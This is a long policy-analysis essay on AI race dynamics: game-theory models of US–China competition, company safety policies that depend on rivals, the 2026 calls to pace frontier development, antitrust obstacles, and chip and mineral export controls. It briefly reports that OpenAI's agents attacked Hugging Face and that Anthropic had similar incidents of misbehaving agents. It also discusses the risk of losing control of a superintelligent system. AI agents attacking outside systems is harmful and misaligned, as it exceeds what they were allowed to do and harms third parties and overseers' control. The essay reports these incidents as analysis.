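In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant two assumptions to Americans who want to race. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The other is that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race would then be extremely dangerous for the United States, because its rivals would also understand the military advantage at stake.

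A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a strong reason to attack the American project before it succeeded. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope to keep the war limited. The United States could avoid this danger if the rival didn't understand what superintelligence meant, but that contradicts the second assumption. The United States could try to keep the project secret, but it would probably be too big to hide. Or the rival might wait because it expected to win the race itself, in which case the United States couldn't count on winning.

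Finishing first would bring other dangers. An AI system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also threaten the country that built it, if that country lost control of it. The system would give a decisive advantage only if it improved too quickly for rivals to keep up, and control is likely to be hardest when improvement is fast. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people who commanded it might gain enough power to destroy the democracy they had meant to protect.

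Katzke and Futerman conclude that mutual restraint is better than winning, so states should race only if they expect others to. The earlier stag hunt illustrates how dangerous racing must be for this to hold. In that game mutual restraint was worth 4, and if racing alone was worth 5, a government did better to race however much it trusted the other. Now suppose that racing might cause a catastrophe worth −10 to both sides. If the chance is above about 7 per cent, racing alone is worth less than 4 on average, and restraint is sensible for a government that trusts the other enough. With a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe whenever anyone races, each government should hold back if it is more than 78 per cent sure that the other will.

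This is a strong reply to people who say that superintelligence would decide everything but treat the race as an ordinary competition. It is less convincing to someone who thinks the danger is small. In the example, a government that put the chance of catastrophe at 3 per cent would still prefer to race. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely a loss of control is, so they can't show that such a government is wrong. But the government would also have to explain why a nuclear-armed rival would let it win.

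The agreement Katzke and Futerman propose may be harder to achieve than they suggest. They expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI and to be separate from the rest of the economy, which would make an agreement easier to check. But if superintelligence grew out of the commercial models that companies already sell, inspectors would have no separate project to look for. Katzke and Futerman also think the United States could keep a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence, but China might not be able to tell the difference.

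### What happens when people play?

The designer of a mathematical model decides what the players believe, but people in an exercise bring their own beliefs. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises about how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Participants who thought the first country to get AGI would gain an advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Participants' advice also depended on how much time they thought was available, which depended on what they meant by AGI.

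This fits the prediction that a bigger prize for coming first makes people less cautious, though cause and effect could run the other way. People who already favour aggressive policies may be quicker to believe in a first-mover advantage. The models also leave out the dispute over the meaning of AGI, because they assume that everyone knows when it has arrived.

RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game about the possibility that the United States or China would use cyberattacks, military force or other extreme measures against the other's AI industry to protect a lead or to stop the rival from reaching AGI first. RAND designed the game to explore when competitors would take such measures, how their beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the risks they accept, and what makes the competition more or less stable.

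RAND presents its lessons from the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses. A few plays can't show how often real governments would attack, and players who order a strike don't have to live with the consequences. But players may think of responses that the designer of a mathematical model left out, such as a partial attack, a private warning or a refusal to believe the intelligence they receive.

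### Which predictions survive?

The models' biggest weakness is that their payoffs are assumed, not measured, and small changes can reverse the result. In the first RAND example, a country that held back alone had a 30 per cent chance of being first. If that chance were 40 per cent, the gain from accelerating alone would fall from 16 to 8, less than the shared cost of 10, and the prisoner's dilemma would disappear. Nobody can measure the chance precisely enough to know whether the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma.

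The most reliable prediction is that rivals take fewer risks when losing is less terrible. Lower enmity reduces the danger in the 2013 model and never increases it in the 2022 model. In the RAND report, a smaller difference between first and second place has a similar effect. If the winner shared enough of its gains to make second place worth 60, the gain from accelerating alone would again fall to 8. But Powell's result about shifts in power suggests that a country with a decisive advantage might no longer have any reason to share.

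Predictions about close races are much less reliable, because the models give different results. In the 2013 model, if the rival knows the leader's ability, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, so a close race is very dangerous. In the 2022 model, unlike the earlier one, developers learn to use the technology more safely as their ability grows, so a close race can be safer because the laggard has caught up. Which model is the better guide to AI depends on whether research that makes a system more capable also teaches its developers how to control it.

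Knowing how capable a rival is can encourage cutting corners on safety, but knowing that the rival is keeping its promise can make cooperation possible. Governments might therefore do better to share proof that they are following safety rules than details of how capable their best models are. However, it may be hard to prove this without revealing those details.

All these models also leave out some especially dangerous rivals. The two models that include enmity don't allow for a government that would prefer a shared disaster to a rival's victory. The RAND report gives both countries the same payoffs, although Abraham and colleagues note that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced model. If so, a Chinese government might see little benefit in accelerating, while an American government that assumed China shared its goal would race against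 it anyway.

The models treat each state or team as a single actor with clear goals, although real governments are often divided. The RAND report also assumes that governments direct their companies. The teams in the 2013 model most resemble companies, but they care only about who builds the first AI and whether it works. They have no investors or customers, so the model can't show what a company would do if it wanted to slow down but feared running out of money before the race ended.

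## Why do AI companies answer one another's moves when many would rather go slower?

A developer that holds a model back for more testing keeps paying for staff and computers while its rivals sell something newer. Its customers and investors can move to a rival, as can researchers who want to work on the best models. Before listing its shares in November 2026, Anthropic told investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue, as Tech Trenches' sceptical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. It still raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Its investors presumably expect it to keep growing.

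Suppose two developers each earn 10 a month when their models are equally good. Each could delay its next model by three months to make it safer, which would be worth 5 to it. If both wait, neither loses customers and each ends the three months with 35. If only one waits, it earns 6 a month while the other earns 14, so it ends with 23 and its rival with 42. If neither waits, each ends with 30. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position in the same terms.

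A company may also hurry because it thinks a rival would be less careful. Suppose each of two developers thinks its own AI would have a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster and its rival's would have a 15 per cent chance. If they have even odds of finishing first, each puts the overall risk at 10 per cent. If hurrying raised a company's chance of finishing first to 70 per cent and its own risk to 7 per cent, it would expect the overall risk to fall to 9.4 per cent, so hurrying would seem safer. But if both are equally careful and both hurry, their odds of finishing first stay even and the true risk rises from 5 per cent to 7.

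### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Several developers have published rules on what they will do before they train or release a dangerous model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could contribute to severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause within a day.

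The reasoning behind the clause is that a second dangerous model may add little to the danger from the first. Suppose a rival's unguarded model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack from 1 to 5 per cent. Attackers who already have that model gain little from another, so an unguarded OpenAI model might raise the chance only to 5.5 per cent. Half a point may not look like a meaningful increase, but if ten developers each added that much, together they would add 5 points, more than the 4 added by the first company.

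One company's lapse can spread even if the others keep their rules. Suppose three developers test new models for 12, 10 and 8 weeks, and the first two promise only to test a week longer than their least careful rival. If the third cuts its testing to 2 weeks, the others can cut theirs to 3, and the average falls from 10 weeks to less than 3. The third company then has little reason to go back to 8 weeks. OpenAI's limit on overall risk could stop this decline, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has reached that limit.

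Anthropic once promised to pause if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that pledge in the version that took effect in February. The company argued that if a careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It conceded that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic was therefore responding to something it expected its rivals to do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

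The old pledge had been weaker than it sounded. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by a supporter of the change, notes that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. The pledge still constrained the company a little, because Anthropic had to rewrite it in public and face criticism.

Anthropic's new policy promises delays in two situations. If Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with similarly capable models have contained the risk, it will wait until it is at least as careful as they are. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, when the temptation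 to neglect safety is strongest. Anthropic promises some protections regardless of what its rivals do, and it clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit (Anthropic, 2026).

The second situation may be rare. If five competitors each had an independent 90 per cent chance of providing strong evidence of safety, the chance that all five would do so would be about 59 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it would fall to about 33 per cent.

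OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules also differ when nobody knows how careful a rival is. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards until it confirms that the rival has lapsed, while Anthropic has promised to delay only if it confirms that the rival is safe. A false rumour about a rival is therefore less likely to start a race under OpenAI's clause.

### Who was answering whom in 2026?

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI development, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. One signer, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the speed-up he expected to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, according to Axios. Although the statement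 was addressed to governments, each company could also learn from it that some of its rivals' staff wanted to slow down.

OpenAI's pause that summer is the clearest case of a company reacting to its own incident. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had forced the company to pause training, and that it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

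Anthropic's next move was partly a reaction to the same attack. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and the attack showed what a group of misbehaving agents could do. Amodei urged every developer to act as if it had been attacked itself, and admitted that Anthropic had had similar but less severe incidents. He also repeated the employees' phrase, so pressure from staff may have contributed.

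Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, that developers in democracies coordinate on safety standards and pace, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Within hours, Altman said he agreed and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. OpenAI had its own reasons for caution by then, but it was probably responding to Amodei, since the promise was unusual and came on the same day as his. The promise didn't require either company to slow down.

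A developer could also decline to join an industry-wide slowdown, arguing that it is unnecessary if each company delays its own models when it finds a problem. Someone who thinks companies can judge their own models could reasonably hold this position. A company that hoped to catch up while others waited could also make this argument, and a rival couldn't tell from the statement which motive was behind it.

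On 29 September the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves. Amodei later noted that it recommended steps similar to his own. A company that let in outside evaluators after that date might have been responding to Anthropic, the government or both.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) called for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described what Anthropic had done voluntarily. The company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its basic abilities, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He also said that no incident or suspected incident had caused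 the delay.

Anthropic told investors on 26 October that it had decided to delay pretraining a new model for more than a month, so it can't have been reacting to anything its rivals did in November. It may have been acting on its own September proposal, preparing for laws it hoped to see, or trying to reassure worried employees. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios report, says that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

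Rivals also had to judge how much the delay set Anthropic back. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News. But smaller experiments continued, which recovered some of the lost time, and a company that meant to race would also want better security to stop thieves from copying its model.

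Tech Trenches adds that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or could check when the work resumed. Anthropic had released two new models on 9 November, and its shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning it announced the delay. The rise is weak evidence that the delay did the company little harm, because index funds had to buy the shares that day anyway. The warning to investors is better evidence that the delay was real, since a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences.

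A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence could surpass human abilities. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before passing each limit. This looks less like a reply than Altman's statement in September did, because OpenAI's proposal was quite different from Anthropic's and both companies had a reason to choose that day, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also spoke that day, but he was answering a government, at least in form. He supported a call by Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

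### Why can't they simply agree to slow down?

Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, because customers would get less for their money. Six days after Amodei's September essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which Elon Musk runs. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs accept each company's right to slow down on its own but consider a collective slowdown illegal. They cite the essay and the other leaders' public replies as evidence of an agreement. The replies were useful to both the companies and the plaintiffs because they showed that rivals might slow down too.

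The law is less of an obstacle to other kinds of cooperation. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 policy in which American competition authorities said companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks. Two developers could probably warn each other about a trick hackers were using to get past their safeguards. But the policy doesn't necessarily cover an agreement that neither will release a model before March, because developers compete partly on release dates.

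Current and former officials doubt that AI companies need an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established companies would use it to keep out newcomers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The officials have a good case when companies only want to share safety information, though Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of an investigation may deter companies from joint testing that would clearly help the public. But Amodei seems right that companies need government support to agree on pace. He suggested that the government could "at least enable" such talks without taking part.

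A law could impose the same limits on everyone, so no company would have to trust another's promise. Amodei wants Congress to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to develop the next one. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture" because big companies can absorb fixed costs that small ones can't. If compliance cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 per cent of it on compliance, while a company with $100 million would spend half. Congress could reduce some of this disadvantage by exempting small developers, though safety advocates worry about small models too. Congress had not passed such a law by early December.

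An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them. If each 60-to-90-day wait delayed the next American model by the same amount, and Chinese developers kept their pace, a six-month lead would disappear after two or three generations of models. This is partly why he rejects a complete pause and wants to keep export controls on chips.

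Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making superintelligence very safe would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead would allow. He wants the United States to pause AI research soon, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. A domestic slowdown might be enough if a safe design needs only another year or two, as Amodei hopes, but if it needs ten, Lifland is right that it can't be done without China. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, objects to the fear of China on different grounds, arguing that AI leads vanish within months, so a country that drops safety rules to get ahead gives up lasting protection for a brief advantage.

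Companies would also need a way to check on one another. Lawfare, a legal website, quotes a market-leading developer as expecting to slow down or pause if others near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". At present, companies mostly can't verify whether their rivals have slowed down or paused. As with two countries, a company that secretly resumed training would gain more the longer the others took to find out.

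Evaluators inside each company could shorten that time, which is why Amodei regards them as the key to verifying any agreement on pace. They would still have to make hard judgments. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research meant to make future models more capable, but exempts safety and security work. A project to make a model follow instructions more reliably could count as capability research or as safety work, and Anthropic decides which.

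### Can competition make companies safer?

Amodei argues that competition can also push companies to behave better, which he calls a race to the top. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

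Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but OpenAI's documents give it some support. The *Preparedness Framework* acknowledges that two of OpenAI's reports on its models parallel Anthropic's, and that a recent Meta framework influenced OpenAI's criteria for which dangers to track. Abiri adds that clear rules can attract investment and speed up development, because companies and investors know what to expect. A business that wants an AI agent to handle its payroll may well pay more for one that has passed independent tests.

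These pressures work best on safety measures that outsiders can see and that take little time. Customers and recruits can see a published report or a well-known testing programme, but few would notice if a company skipped the last month of testing and nothing went wrong. In its policy, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's much better safeguard if it could adopt it for similar or less effort, but it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

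Amodei also concedes that a company has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A developer could build better models than it otherwise would in order to set an example, and its rivals might copy the models faster than the safeguards. Amodei says that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead for safety. In October he said it had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead. If so, the delay gave any rival that kept working several months to catch up.

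## Have American and Chinese measures on chips and minerals gone further than either side wanted?

Amodei's plan for American companies to slow down relies on export controls to keep Chinese developers short of computing power. Washington first imposed broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. Beijing has since responded by restricting minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. In autumn 2025 each government announced measures that could have disrupted factories around the world, then agreed within weeks to suspend them.

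### From chips to minerals

The 2022 rules required a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Washington tightened the rules in 2023, partly because the American chipmaker Nvidia had designed slightly weaker chips that stayed within the limits. China had less to withhold in chips than in raw materials. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80 per cent of its natural graphite, according to American government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026).

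| Date | Step | Stated purpose | How the other side described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US licences for advanced chips and chipmaking machines | To keep them out of Chinese weapons and military AI | An abuse of export controls to preserve American dominance |
| August 2023 | Chinese licences for gallium and germanium | National security, with no particular country as the target | A reason to find other suppliers |
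| December 2024 | US limits on memory chips, and about 140 more names on a blacklist | To slow China's production of chips for military AI | Economic coercion |
| December 2024 | Chinese ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | National security and non-proliferation | Coercion |
| April 2025 | Chinese licences for seven rare earths | National security and non-proliferation | Retaliation for tariffs |

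The stated purposes are weak evidence of motive, since either government could cite national security for almost anything. The timing is better evidence. China announced its December 2024 ban the day after the American limits, and VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that observers widely saw it as retaliation. The 2023 licences came months after the nearest American step, so they are less clearly connected to it.

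In April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for rare-earth metals used in magnets for cars, missiles and much else. In the same month Washington stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had made to satisfy earlier American limits. Washington relented in July, but Beijing then told its largest technology companies not to buy some of the chips Nvidia had made for China. According to SoylentNews, Beijing claimed that Chinese chips were now just as capable.

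### The crisis of autumn 2025

On 29 September 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the Affiliates Rule. Exporters already needed a licence to sell certain goods to a blacklisted company, but usually not to a company it owned. The new rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which blacklisted ones together held at least half the shares. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains that the rule applied if, for example, one held 30 per cent and another 20 per cent. The department said it was closing a loophole, and modelled the ownership test on one the US Treasury had long used for sanctions.

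Ten days later China announced much wider controls on rare earths. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export some products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of the value. Officials would decide case by case whether to allow the use of rare earths in advanced chips and in AI research with potential military applications. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China also restricted industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. Beijing said it wanted to keep these materials out of weapons, while Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, accused it of trying to seize power over global supply chains.

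On 10 October Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November, and controls on critical software. He and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The United States agreed to suspend the Affiliates Rule in exchange for China suspending its new rare-earth controls, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). Trump never imposed the 100 per cent tariff. He also cut the overall tariff on Chinese goods from 57 to 47 per cent, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Chine : Washington met en garde ses entreprises contre des risques « accrus »* (2026).

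Trump said China's reply to the Affiliates Rule had surprised him, but he had reason to say so whether or not it was true, because it made Beijing look like the aggressor. If, to use invented numbers, the rule brought the United States 3 units of benefit and a severe Chinese reply would do it 8 units of harm, issuing the rule made sense only if the chance of such a reply was below three in eight. Officials may have thought the chance was lower than that. They may also have expected to trade the rule away, or cared more about closing the loophole than about harm that other departments would have to deal with. China had restricted rare earths only six months earlier, so a severe reply was at least foreseeable.

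It is harder to show that Beijing misunderstood the rule. Its Commerce Ministry complained that Washington had imposed a series of restrictions within weeks of trade talks in Madrid, and that the rule affected thousands of Chinese companies, which was a reasonable description of what the rule did. But Beijing may have misread the intention behind it if it thought Trump had decided to break an understanding when officials were only closing a loophole. In that case the rule was a clear example of inadvertent escalation.

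American officials suspected that China had planned its controls well before the rule, and the controls were elaborate for something drafted in ten days. But a government that feared more American restrictions would probably have prepared a reply in advance, so early planning is only weak evidence that Beijing would have acted without the rule. Greer said that Washington tried to arrange a call when it learned of the controls and that Beijing put it off. If so, the two governments missed an early chance to find out what the other had meant by its measures.

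### A truce with expiry dates

Neither government gave up the measures it had suspended. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that the US Commerce Department can reinstate the Affiliates Rule without further notice. China still requires the export licences for rare earths that it introduced in April 2025. It suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, but kept a ban on sales to the American armed forces.

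Trump and Xi met again in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September. The meetings produced a Board of Trade, a framework for reducing tariffs on $30 billion of goods and an agreement to communicate better about AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The governments also extended the truce from November to 10 January 2027. Even so, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was buying soybeans as promised but was behind on other farm products, as ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reports. Washington also complains that Beijing hasn't made rare earths as easy to obtain as it promised.

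When the United States eased its chip controls, the Chinese government advised companies to hold off buying. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which is much more powerful than the H20 but less advanced than Nvidia's best chips. In January the Commerce Department issued rules that capped exports to China at half the number of chips shipped to American customers (Financial Express, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, 2026). By May Washington had approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, but Nvidia hadn't delivered any chips to them because they had followed their government's advice.

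Beijing had reason to discourage these purchases because it wanted companies to use Chinese chips, but it reportedly also feared that the H200s had hidden vulnerabilities. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* connects this fear to the 25 per cent share of sales that Washington wanted. To collect its share legally, the US government had to route the chips through American territory, where someone might tamper with them. This arrangement may therefore have made Beijing more suspicious of Washington's concession.

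Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, but then stopped shipping them without explaining why. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter mainland China.

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Washington restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced American chips in foreign data centres. A data centre anywhere in the world now needs an American licence to provide Chinese companies with large amounts of computing power from these chips. Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* notes exemptions for many American-owned companies. Washington said it was preventing Chinese companies from evading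 existing controls.

China's Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from the "important consensus reached by the two heads of state" and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But a week later it extended the suspension of its mineral ban to 27 January, choosing not to use its most obvious means of retaliation.

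The two governments still clashed over other issues. On 25 November Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods because of excess manufacturing capacity. On 30 November it warned American companies about six Chinese decrees that it said made doing business there riskier. It predicted that China would call the decrees routine and insisted that they were not. On the same day Beijing announced that it would require export licences for legged robots that could have military uses. The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026) called this a tit-for-tat response to American restrictions on foreign robots in July.

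### Spiral, bargaining or domestic politics?

The record can be read partly as a spiral, in which each side takes the other's defensive steps as proof of hostility. Officials on both sides describe their own controls as security measures and the other's as coercion. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, warned after the November rule that China needed to stop a "spiral of additional export controls". But a spiral doesn't easily explain why both governments retreated so quickly in 2025, or why Beijing renewed its concession on minerals after Washington had tightened its rules on chips.

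Deliberate bargaining explains those retreats better. At Busan the governments exchanged one suspension for another, and they later extended both to the same date. The Straits Times reports that China's mineral controls had helped make Washington back down. National Law Review says the return of the Affiliates Rule may depend as much on trade diplomacy as on compliance policy. If both sides impose restrictions partly to have something to trade, a long list of threats may be less alarming than it looks.

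But Washington gained little by suspending the Affiliates Rule. Before 29 September 2025 it had no such rule, and China had not announced its wider rare-earth controls. A month later Washington suspended the rule in exchange for relief from Chinese controls that may have been a response to it. Beijing could feel more satisfied, because it had shown that its minerals gave it influence. The bargaining gave the two sides a way out of the crisis, but it is less convincing as something American officials planned from the start.

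Domestic politics helps most in explaining the chip rule of November 2026. Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia on 12 November after reports of several affairs, including one with a Chinese executive who, according to US officials, had been in contact with a Chinese spy agency. His resignation drew attention to his lobbying for chip sales to China, and the new rule appeared four days later. *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (WXXI News, 2026) reports that Huang later testified that he had no reason to think the executive had taken anything from his devices, and that Nvidia complied with export laws.

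The administration was also divided. Bessent had complained that the Commerce Department was slow to restrict certain chips, and the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the department to write the November rule. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* quoted Chen Hong, a Chinese academic, who blamed domestic pressure and power struggles between departments. Trump seemed to favor a different approach. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reported that he told reporters, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there." He then lobbied for Huang, whom Nvidia's board reinstated on 23 November.

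China has competing domestic interests too. Limiting imports of the H200 hurts Chinese companies that want more computing power but helps Chinese chipmakers. Outsiders know less about debates inside the Chinese government than about those in Washington. Even for the United States, domestic politics explains the timing of controls better than their existence. Presidents Biden and Trump both restricted China's access to advanced chips, though they disagreed about much else.

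How Beijing responds to a restriction can depend on what it thinks caused it. In an invented example, Chinese officials are 70 per cent sure that Trump wants to keep the truce when the November rule appears. They think a president who didn't want the truce would issue such a rule 90 per cent of the time. If they think a president who did want it would issue the rule only 30 per cent of the time, their confidence should fall to about 44 per cent. If they think domestic pressure would lead him to issue it 80 per cent of the time, their confidence should fall only to about 67 per cent. Garcia Herrero says officials in Beijing do recognise the divisions in Washington, which may help explain their restraint.

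Records from inside the two governments would help most in choosing between the three explanations. Evidence that the officials behind the Affiliates Rule expected no serious reply would support the explanation that a mistake set off a spiral. A memo proposing to suspend the rule in exchange for rare earths would support bargaining, and evidence that a department rushed out a rule to satisfy Congress would support domestic politics. Chinese records would be just as important, especially any that showed when Beijing drafted its October controls and what would have persuaded it not to use them.

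Without such records, the expiry of the suspensions in January offers a partial test. If one government lets a suspension lapse after making a specific demand, and restores it when the other agrees, it is probably bargaining. If an unrelated security measure leads to retaliation in a new area, and neither side can explain how to stop, that would suggest a spiral. A new restriction that follows a congressional hearing or a scandal would suggest domestic politics. These signs could appear together, because a rule with domestic origins could still frighten the other side or be used in bargaining.

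The autumn 2025 crisis probably went further than either side wanted. On present evidence, it looks most like a miscalculation that the two governments corrected by bargaining, while the November 2026 rule looks mostly like a product of domestic politics. It is much less clear that either government regrets its older controls, because Washington still wants to keep its best chips from China and Beijing still wants to keep its minerals from the American armed forces.

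### Is China racing to AGI?

Washington's chip controls rest partly on the belief that China is competing to build the most powerful AI. CNAS examined whether China is pursuing AGI, using four ways of interpreting what is happening in the country. It concluded that none was enough by itself, and that China's approach was a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. Americans can therefore choose the evidence that fits what they already believe.

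There is a good case that China is competing in earnest. Patria.cz's *Největší trh světa pootevírá dveře* reports that the government has made chips and AI a top priority, has promised to catch up with the United States, and was preparing up to $70 billion in new incentives for its chip industry. BGR's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (2026) reports that China has built large data centres without Nvidia chips, including a one-gigawatt site opened by the developer Zhipu. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, said in remarks reported by VOA that China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up.

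American officials also suspect that Chinese companies obtain banned chips illegally. According to a lawmaker who heard his testimony, Huang acknowledged to members of Congress that some American AI chips had been diverted to China but did not specify that they were Nvidia's. Companies that take such risks want computing power badly, but they could want it to sell chatbots, improve factories or advertise more effectively, and their government may not share their priorities.

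Beijing's treatment of the H200 is the strongest evidence against a Chinese race to AGI. Alibaba and ByteDance were each reportedly interested in ordering more than 200,000 of the chips. A government that thought AGI was only a year or two away, and was determined to build it first, would probably have let them. Instead, Beijing left hundreds of thousands of the chips in Hong Kong and pushed companies towards Chinese ones. This is weaker evidence against a long-term ambition. Beijing could be preparing for a longer race, in which reliable domestic supplies would matter more than a quick gain, or it could sincerely fear American sabotage.

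American companies have helped to spread the idea of a race. *When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, describes technology actors in its subtitle as "power brokers" in the US–China "AI Race". Rendall and colleagues cite it when they say that a narrative of a race already under way has taken hold in the United States. The argument over chip sales partly shows why companies find this narrative useful.

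On 1 December Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia was determined to help America stay ahead in AI. Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026) reports his argument that a ban on all chip sales would push China to build up its own industry. Nvidia would also like to sell more in China, a market he had valued at $50 billion. Amodei, by contrast, thinks the United States shouldn't sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. His company competes with Chinese developers, which would benefit from better chips. Both men may believe what they say, but each cites the AI race in support of a policy that would also suit his business.

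Lobbying of this kind can affect government decisions. Trump allowed H200 sales after months of lobbying by Huang, although the meeting with Xi in Busan may also have mattered. Nvidia, Anthropic and Meta all have something to gain from government attention to the race, so lawmakers who hear about it from them have less independent evidence than the number of speakers suggests. A company's claims about China can still be true when it has a financial interest in them.

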